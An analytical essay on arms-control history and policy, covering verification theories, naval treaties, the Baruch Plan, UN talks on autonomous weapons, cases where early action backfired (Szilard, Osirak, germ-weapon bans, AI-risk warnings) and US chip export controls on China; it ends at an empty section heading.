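Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make the inspection problem worst. They look at how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which they call distinguishability, and at how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which they call integration. If a weapon looks like a civilian product, a rival needs closer inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is everywhere, close inspections expose a great many other secrets. They sorted 29 cases, covering 24 technologies, into four groups:

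| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian versions | The best prospects. Long-range missiles after 1970 and early satellites (2 cases). | Agreements rely on spying or on restricted inspections. Warships, armoured vehicles and lasers (16 cases). |
| Hard to tell from civilian versions | States need intrusive inspections but can often tolerate them. Nuclear technology (6 cases). | A "dead zone" for agreements. Cyber weapons, drones and satellites after 1970 (5 cases). |

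Among the five cases in the dead zone, the only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

The history of space weapons supports the theory well because satellites moved from one of its groups of technologies to another. In 1967 a satellite did one or two jobs, and American analysts could usually tell which. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses both depended on satellites. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans had no good way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could expose sensitive military and civilian information.

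Worsening relations can't fully explain the failure. The talks were already in trouble before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in June of that year the same governments had signed a treaty limiting missiles, which were easy to identify.

Still, Vaynman and Volpe did the sorting themselves, knowing how each case had turned out. Some of their labels also depend on the period. They classify military aircraft as easy to distinguish from civilian aircraft, but in 1921 British officials saw little difference between commercial and military aviation.

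### Battleships and displacement

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was signed late in the battleship era. Britain, the United States and Japan were planning large new fleets after the First World War, and Japan was spending about a third of its government budget on its navy. The treaty stopped most construction of new battleships for ten years and required the signatories to scrap many that were already built or under construction. It fixed the tonnage of the British, American and Japanese battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy.

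Both theories explain why the powers could agree on battleships. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and looked nothing like a cargo ship. The British Admiralty thought inspections unnecessary because no one could seriously doubt how many ships a country had or how large their guns were. Rivals would have seen a violation long before the ship was ready, which would have given them time to respond.

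The same powers could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. Factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers, and conscription could fill an army quickly, so each government would have needed inspectors to check the others. Britain refused inspections, and Coe and Vaynman quote its ministers worrying that inspectors would reveal "the bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British promise to help against Germany.

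The battleship limits held until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936. Without them the race would probably have gone on for some years, though the expense might have slowed it, as with Germany after 1911. Congress was already reluctant to pay for the American ships, and Japan could hardly afford its own.

Meanwhile the competition moved to smaller ships. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit their number. Navies built up to these limits, and by the mid-1930s Britain, Japan and the United States had each built or ordered at least a dozen cruisers with 8-inch guns. This is displacement, the movement of competition from a restricted technology to an unrestricted one. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop it because the British and Americans wanted different kinds of cruiser. The London Naval Treaty of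 1930 capped the number of cruisers.

A treaty can succeed even if it shifts some spending to other weapons. If navies save 100 on battleships and spend 40 more on cruisers, they still save 60, and Coe and Vaynman find that the powers spent less on large warships for over a decade. The Washington Naval Treaty's effect on stability is harder to judge, because it also let Japan and the United States turn unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which suited surprise attack much better than battleships did. Two of Japan's converted carriers, Akagi and Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

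### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs, and would inspect all other atomic activities. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union replied that the bombs should be eliminated before the controls were set up.

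A United Nations commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement, the plan was never carried out, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb less than three years later.

Coe and Vaynman's theory fits this failure closely. They argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less checking than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when nobody else has any. Baruch asked for zero, so inspectors would have had to search the vast, secretive Soviet Union thoroughly. At the time, the United States still held its bombs and its war planners had poor maps of Soviet industry, so Soviet leaders could reasonably have seen the inspections as a way of choosing targets. A 1951 CIA report observed that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less able to conceal its activities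 but would also require the United States to reveal more of its own secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory would have suggested better prospects. Nuclear plants can serve peaceful or military purposes but have few other uses, so inspecting them should expose little about the rest of a country's forces. This reasoning fits the non-proliferation treaty of 1968. West Germany accepted inspections of its nuclear plants, and worried more about industrial spies than about its army's secrets. The reasoning fits 1946 less well, because inspectors would have had to look for plants that a government was hiding, and the nuclear programme was itself the most important secret. The number of uses a technology has seems to be a poor guide when one state has the weapon and the other is racing to build it.

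Perhaps no inspection scheme could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he may have been determined to have one whatever terms he was offered. Niels Bohr had wanted to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, when neither side had one to give up. An earlier approach might have led to better talks, but it would not have made the Soviet Union easier to inspect.

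### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Campaigners began organising against them in 2012 and 2013, and members of the convention that banned blinding lasers first met to discuss them in 2014. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but that armies have not yet deployed such drones widely. There is probably still time to act before autonomous weapons are in wide use, though it is late.

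The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of possible rules without deciding whether they should be binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the experts' text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Brazil and six other countries proposed to start negotiating. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But all 128 members must agree to any decision, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

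The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The conference's president told reporters that some governments had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The experts will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. She acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and restrictions on the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down" and said delay puts civilians at risk. Nakamitsu and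 the campaigners disagree mainly about whether two more years of talks will produce anything. There is reason to doubt it, because an agreement requires consensus and the countries that blocked a stronger text in November can do so again in 2028.

Some observers want to move the talks on autonomous weapons to a forum where no single country has a veto. Campaigners did this with landmines, and a treaty banned them in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty without the leading military powers might discourage smaller countries from using autonomous weapons, but it would do little to slow a race between those powers.

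Verification would be difficult in any forum. Vaynman and Volpe put drones in their dead zone and expect military AI to end up there too. Two drones with identical hardware may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval, and an update could change that overnight. To check, an inspector would need to examine the software, which could reveal how to defeat the drone and perhaps other weapons that run similar programs. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, where inspections that would reassure one side would endanger the other.

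Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do with such technologies rather than what they own. The laser ban works partly this way, because doctors would probably notice if many soldiers came home blind. Autonomous weapons leave less obvious evidence. Public information does not always show how much a person was involved in an attack (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026), so a government accused of breaking the rules could say that an officer had approved the strike.

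Humanitarian rules would not necessarily make the great powers' rivalry safer either. Klare noted in 2020 that efforts to control autonomous weapons concentrated on whether they could tell soldiers from civilians, and neglected the risk that a swarm of them might attack a rival's nuclear forces or command systems and set off a nuclear war. He proposed separate agreements against such attacks, but powerful states might want to be able to make them in a war. They would give up much less by banning unpredictable weapons, because commanders already have reason to avoid a weapon that might attack the wrong side.

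## When has early action made a cycle worse?

Critics of the talks on autonomous weapons mostly say the talks have achieved too little. Other early actions have a worse reputation because critics say they caused the danger they were meant to prevent. This is called a backfire, when early action makes a vicious cycle faster, more likely or harder to stop than inaction would have.

A bad outcome after an early action doesn't prove that the action made things worse. The people who acted may have moved too soon, before they could learn that the danger was smaller than they thought. They may have chosen a method that would have failed at any time. Or the outcome might have happened whatever they did.

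### Szilard and the atomic bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when nobody knew of a material that could sustain one. He patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. Britain's leading physicists responded coolly, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind. Szilard complained that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late.

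After German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi to keep work on the subject secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

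In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing. He promised to cable if they decided to. No cable came for weeks, and Joliot's team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons, the particles that could keep a chain reaction going. Fermi's group had found the same thing and agreed to hold back its papers, and two prominent British physicists promised support. But Joliot refused to join the pact. His team believed only two refugees were promoting it and doubted that everyone would keep to it. A mistaken news report had also made them think an American group had already published their result. On 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

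Szilard's campaign failed, but it did not backfire. Joliot's team was already working on the problem and would have published without his letter. Even if the campaign had succeeded, it might not have gained much time. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of each other.

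Szilard had more success in 1940, when he and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published an accurate figure and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the institute. She concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much, since Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

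Critics have a better case against the letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. They wrote it out of fear of a German bomb, and the United States went on to build the bomb that started the race with the Soviet Union. But the letter's direct effect was small. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which first met on 21 October 1939, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. The committee did very little. In 1941 its chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists, and the physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly from Britain to find out why nobody had answered. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on the project in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

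Grace concludes that the committee does not appear to have caused this later acceleration. Frisch and Peierls, whose memorandum set off the British work, did more than Einstein to start the American race. Ord gives Szilard the largest role in first involving the American government. This is compatible with Grace's view, because the government was involved for years without hurrying.

The fear of Germany was also reasonable at the time. The German war office started a secret nuclear project in spring 1939, and in April 1942 German physicists reached an important milestone in reactor research, three months before the Americans. That year, however, Germany decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. When Werner Heisenberg, its leading nuclear physicist, heard about Hiroshima while in British custody, he suggested that some American dilettante had been bluffing. Restricted Data's *What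 did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) cautions that German scientists shared so little with each other that one man's surprise does not show what the others knew.

The Allies made their clearest mistake later, when they failed to check whether the danger was still real. Ord finds it puzzling that they spied so little on the German programme before the Normandy landings of 1944. Late that year an Allied team in Europe found that Germany had no bomb, but the Manhattan Project carried on at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is usually described as the only scientist who left the project because Germany had no bomb.

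### What silence gave away

In the summer of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on uranium fission before printing them, and within a few weeks he and his colleagues controlled what the country published on it. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals, noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped writing about fission, and concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb. That April he wrote to Stalin, complaining that the main argument against uranium was that success "would be too good", in the translation quoted by Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023).

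Ord says that the Soviets had already drawn this conclusion in 1940, when well-known names disappeared from the journals. Whichever date is right, Moscow soon had much better evidence. John Cairncross, a spy in London, sent it a summary of the British report in September 1941, and by early 1942 several agents had reported that Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on a bomb. The Soviet programme still had only about 20 scientists in 1943, and Stalin greatly expanded it after Hiroshima. Flyorov's letter therefore probably made little difference, but Soviet spying is often estimated to have saved one or two years.

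Evidence of a rival's secret project was still useful to other governments. They were reluctant to pay for a bomb without knowing whether anyone could build one, and the project suggested that someone thought it possible. But American secrecy also kept technical results from other countries, including a paper that pointed towards plutonium, and such results are much more useful than knowing that a rival is trying.

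The United States gave away another clue in 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, its official account of the project. The second version lacked a sentence about a problem in running reactors, which officials had removed. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and concluded from the deletion that the problem was important.

Ord isn't sure that the United States could realistically have hidden its silence about fission. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but famous physicists still stopped appearing in print. Acting earlier would probably have helped, because if physicists had accepted Szilard's plan in 1935, there would have been no busy public discussion of fission to stop suddenly.

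### Advertising germ weapons

Bans and public warnings can draw others to the danger, a risk known as an attention hazard. A common example is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. Ishii Shiro, an army doctor, later ran Japan's germ-weapons programme, whose staff killed thousands of people. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* says the ban gave Ishii the idea, because he reasoned that a weapon the whole world wanted to outlaw could be useful to Japan.

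Ishii may well have said this, but he was raising money at the time. He also told his superiors that germs would be cheaper than conventional weapons. *Factories of Death*, a London Review of Books review of Sheldon Harris's history of the programme, describes how skilfully he promoted his expertise to keep the funds coming. A ban signed by the great powers would have helped him argue for funding, even if he already wanted to do the research.

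The timing also suggests other causes. Ishii's programme grew mainly after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, which gave him a remote place to work and prisoners to experiment on. Other countries had become interested in germ weapons without any ban to prompt them. German agents had infected Allied horses and mules during the First World War, and France began studying germ weapons in the early 1920s.

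The Protocol had a serious weakness in that it did not stop states from acquiring or stockpiling the weapons (Zanders 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which gave them a reason to keep some ready. Still, Zanders credits the Protocol with making these weapons illegitimate and so laying the foundations for later treaties that banned them entirely. Even if the Protocol did encourage Ishii, an assessment of its effects should include those treaties.

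The evidence that warnings influenced al-Qaeda is more direct. In late 2001 the American journalist Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that the group's leaders had used. It held an April 1999 memo about biological and chemical weapons by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy. Al-Zawahiri wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. American officials had been talking about these weapons. In 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to illustrate the danger of anthrax.

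Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had little reason to invent this. But it is hard to believe that "only" American warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention to such weapons. A Japanese cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground had made news around the world in 1995, and a defector later testified that al-Qaeda had tried to buy uranium even earlier. The warnings may have turned a group that already wanted to kill large numbers of people towards biological weapons. As far as investigators could tell, al-Qaeda had not produced a usable one by the time the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001.

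Warnings also prompt governments to prepare, so an attention hazard has to be weighed against that benefit. If a group has a 20 per cent chance of trying to use such a weapon, and a 10 per cent chance of succeeding if it tries, the risk of a successful attack is 2 per cent. Suppose a public warning leads to better defences that halve the chance of success. The risk falls to 1.5 per cent if the warning also raises the chance of an attempt to 30 per cent, but rises to 2.5 per cent if the chance of an attempt reaches 50 per cent.

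Officials could have kept most of the benefit by briefing hospitals and laboratories in confidence, much as Frisch and Peierls had warned the British government. Instead, they stressed on television how easy the weapons were to make, which would have been a mistake at any time.

### A ban without inspections

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American germ-weapons programme, and in 1972 governments opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

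The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which did weapons research behind a civilian front. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

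It is hard to show that the treaty caused this growth. The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov lobbied its leaders to apply the new genetics to weapons, and he could have made the same case without the treaty. He also wanted to revive Soviet biology, which had suffered for decades because Stalin and his successors backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics.

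Some Soviet officials did not believe that the United States had stopped, and the lack of inspections may have added to their suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American double agents increased it further by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret programme. If he is right, one branch of the American government was undermining a policy that another had adopted.

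The treaty also made cheating more valuable, because a country that keeps a weapon gains more when its rivals have given theirs up. But Nixon had already renounced germ weapons before anyone signed, so the Soviet Union would have had that advantage even without a treaty. The alternative to this treaty was probably a weaker one or none, since Soviet negotiators consistently refused inspections on their territory.

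The Soviet Union built up its germ weapons after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States did not return to them, so the result was not really a vicious cycle. The convention did give outsiders some false confidence, and some Western scientists believed for years the Soviet claim that tainted meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. It is fair to criticize the convention's supporters for accepting a ban they could not enforce, but not for starting an arms race.

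### Bombing a reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, and had failed to persuade France and the United States to stop its construction. Bill Clinton later called the raid "a really good thing", according to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. Many officials thought it had kept Saddam Hussein from getting the bomb.

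Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to challenge this view. Fields relates that Braut-Hegghammer interviewed several of the scientists and described Iraq's pursuit of a weapon before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". In her account, the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Even so, ten years later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

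Reiter reached a similar conclusion in 2005 in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in detention since 1979. He told Jafar that Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel and that the goal was now to build one in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. On Jafar's advice, Iraq stayed in the non-proliferation treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

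Reiter also doubts that Osirak was a good route to a bomb. Estimates of how much plutonium it could make in a year ranged from 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 kilograms (Israel). French technicians were at the site every day, and diverting enough material for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 separate movements of radioactive rods. France could have cut off the fuel as soon as anyone noticed the diversion.

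The best argument in the raid's defence comes from Jeremy Tamsett, who pointed out that the raid pushed Iraq from plutonium to enriched uranium, and that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that inspections would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that by 1991 Iraq had still not solved the problems of designing a weapon. If he is right about the design problems, the raid probably did not affect whether Iraq had a bomb in the Gulf War.

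Iraq may already have had a weapons programme before the raid. In 1975 Saddam publicly described the French deal as the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist, wrote that Saddam ordered one in 1979, though other experts have accused Hamza of exaggerating. Arms Control Wonk (2005) checked the sources in Reiter's footnotes and found that the Iraqi scientists all denied that Osirak was part of a secret weapons programme. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer for International Security, offers a way to reconcile these accounts, which is that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain experience it would need if it later obtained a better reactor.

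Saddam recalled Jafar only three months after the Israeli raid and, by Jafar's account, gave the raid as his reason. Iraq had also been at war with Iran since September 1980, so Saddam might have expanded the programme even without the raid. There is good evidence that the raid made Iraq's effort larger and harder to detect, but weaker evidence that it brought an Iraqi bomb closer, because that depends on what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked.

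A raid can look like a success at first and a mistake later. Suppose Iraq, if left alone, would have had a 3 per cent chance each year of finishing a bomb. A raid makes a bomb impossible for five years, but it also makes Iraq more determined, so the chance is then 8 per cent a year. After five years, the raid has avoided a 14 per cent risk. After ten years, the cumulative risk is 34 per cent with the raid and 26 per cent without it. Much of the argument over Osirak is about how many years to consider, and the Gulf War interrupted Iraq's programme before the raid's long-term effect could be seen.

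*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities, in Iraq and elsewhere, between 1942 and 2007. It found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target country's nuclear programme, and that wartime attacks were less effective because they often missed. The successful attacks came long before the threat was imminent, when other countries are also most likely to condemn an attack.

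Braut-Hegghammer's brief suggests a similar pattern. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that has mastered the technology may speed up. Syria fits this, since there is no good evidence that it rebuilt the suspected reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Iraq fits badly, because it was also at an early stage in 1981 but responded by trying much harder. It had oil money and a physicist able to run the programme, so a country's reaction may depend on more than its progress.

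Of these cases, Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the easiest to call premature. In the late 1970s France developed a reactor fuel much less suitable for weapons work and tried to persuade Iraq to accept it. In May 1981, a month before the raid, France elected François Mitterrand, who wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports. By December his government had decided that if it rebuilt the reactor, it would supply only the safer fuel. The raid may have influenced that decision, though Reiter finds no solid evidence that it did. Iraq would have needed years to make enough plutonium for a bomb, so Israel could have waited at least a few months to see what Mitterrand would do. But Israel would have been relying on French promises, and if the reactor had started running in the meantime, bombing it would have risked spreading radioactive material near Baghdad.

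### Warnings about superintelligence

People who feared superintelligence helped found several of the companies now competing to build it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had long thought that advanced AI might end humanity. He and Demis Hassabis met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by the Singularity Institute, which already warned about superintelligence and later, under a new name, published Grace's study of Szilard.

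Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who had both publicly called AI a grave danger, responded by helping to found OpenAI the following year. In a May 2015 email to Musk, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021.

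Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, is one of the best-known people warning about AI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was needling a critic and may have exaggerated, but he was well placed to know why OpenAI began.

The reasoning was much like that of Frisch and Peierls. People who hear that a technology is dangerous and would give its owner great power may conclude that they should build it before someone worse does. A warning that stresses the power as much as the danger encourages this response.

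Much of the technical progress would have happened without the warnings. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large companies began hiring the few people who understood the method. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working on translation. None of this depended on a fear of superintelligence. The warnings probably affected who led the field and how early anyone aimed at general intelligence. Google hurried to catch up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, so without OpenAI the commercial race might have begun later, though nobody can say how much later. The same fears led companies to hire safety researchers, and without those fears the field might have been slower but less careful.

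A related worry is that talk of a race between countries could cause one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of such talk from those of an actual race. They argued that people who believe they are in a race have a reason to neglect safety and treat possible partners as enemies, and that this behaviour can start a real race. They suggested describing AI in ways that would encourage cooperation instead.

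Talk of a race can start one if the countries face a trust dilemma, in which each should race only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do so. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent, and speeches and newspaper articles raise the American estimate that China will race from 40 to 60 per cent. The United States starts racing, China sees this and starts too, and the false claim that China was racing becomes true. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would race whatever anyone said, so the rhetoric would change little.

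Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes how technology companies promoted the story of an AI race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the story in an essay that opposed safety regulation and called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Alexandr Wang, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, told the American government that it was in a race it had to win.

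This shows that people with an interest in the story spread it, but not that it influenced either government. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy. China had announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. It has also had a more concrete reason to hurry since 2022, when the United States restricted its access to advanced chips.

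Some people who wanted AI to be safe adopted the language of a race so that politicians would listen. Their rhetoric is a better example of early action backfiring than most talk of an AI race, which was never an attempt to restrain AI. Andreessen, for example, was arguing against restraint.

### How far the cases can be trusted

People remember these cases because something went wrong, or because someone wanted an example of what not to do, so the list can show that early action sometimes backfires but not how often. Of the sources here, only Kreps and Fuhrmann tried to examine a whole class of early actions, and they found modest benefits on average rather than a pattern of harm. Szilard, who was first cited as someone who foresaw a danger and reduced it, seems to have done less good than his admirers thought and less harm than his critics thought.

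Some backfires may also stay hidden, because a government that starts a secret programme in response to a rival's warning has no reason to announce it. The Soviet Union concealed most of its germ-weapons programme for well over a decade, and nobody outside al-Qaeda would have known about Zawahiri's memo without a chance purchase in Kabul. So historians could be either underestimating or overestimating the number of backfires.

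The historical evidence that early action makes things worse is therefore strong for a few methods but weak for early action in general. Osirak is good evidence that a limited attack can make a determined government try harder, and the al-Qaeda memo is decent evidence that officials should not advertise how easy a weapon is to make. The cases against the Geneva Protocol, the Biological Weapons Convention and Einstein's letter rely mostly on what happened afterwards, and each outcome had other likely causes. Waiting would have helped in few of these cases. Israel might have learned something useful from a few more months of French diplomacy, but Szilard's secrecy plan suffered from starting too late, and a delay would not have added inspectors to the Biological Weapons Convention.

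## Have controls on AI chips slowed the US-China contest or intensified it?

In October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the United States began requiring licences to sell China the best chips for training AI or the machines that make them. It rarely granted these licences. The controls were early action by denial, in which a state tries to keep a technology from its rival while continuing to develop it itself.

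Developers train large AI models by linking tens of thousands of specialised chips, which together do an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them with machines that only a few firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States can build. This gave the American government an unusual chance to limit China's supply. It said the controls were meant to stop China's armed forces from using the chips to develop weapons. Weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had set a broader aim of keeping as large a lead as possible in technologies like these.

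Supporters say the controls have gained time by keeping China short of computing power. Critics say they have pushed China to make its own chips, intensified the rivalry and made agreement harder. Both could be right, because a policy can hold back China's AI without slowing the race or making war less likely.

### Moves and replies

The American dates below come mostly from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Most of the Chinese dates come from VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025).

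| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | |
| August 2023 | | Restricts gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics |
| October 2023 | Tightens and widens the chip rules | |
| December 2024 | Restricts the memory that AI chips need | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs, and requires licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China | Restricts seven rare earths |
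| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Later bars companies from buying it |
| October 2025 | Threatens a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on software exports | Widens its rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Postpones a rule extending its blacklist to subsidiaries | Suspends its newest mineral controls for a year |
| January 2026 | Allows licensed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip | Lets in only a few |
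| November 2026 | Limits the renting of chips abroad | Extends its suspensions, but only to January 2027 |

Only some of China's steps were responses to chip controls. The December 2024 ban came a day after new American restrictions, and most observers took it as retaliation. But the April 2025 rare-earth controls followed President Donald Trump's tariffs on most of the world.

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, which go into cars, aircraft and missiles. China refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), so it could seriously harm the United States by restricting exports. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restore the supply of these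 materials. If so, China's retaliation led the United States to loosen the controls.

### The H200

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. A January rule limited Nvidia's sales to China to half the number it sold to American customers for domestic use. By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. The companies had reportedly pulled back from the purchases after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026).

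Chinese companies seem to have wanted Nvidia's H200 chips, although they appeared to be ordering few. In January Beijing gave three companies permission to buy more than 400,000, and in March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had purchase orders from many Chinese customers (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*, 2026). In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August China let in the first deliveries, deciding case by case.

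Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. Dividing the sales by that number gives $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of the normal price, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. But both reports suggest a shortage of Chinese import permits rather than of orders.

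### Smuggling, renting and copying

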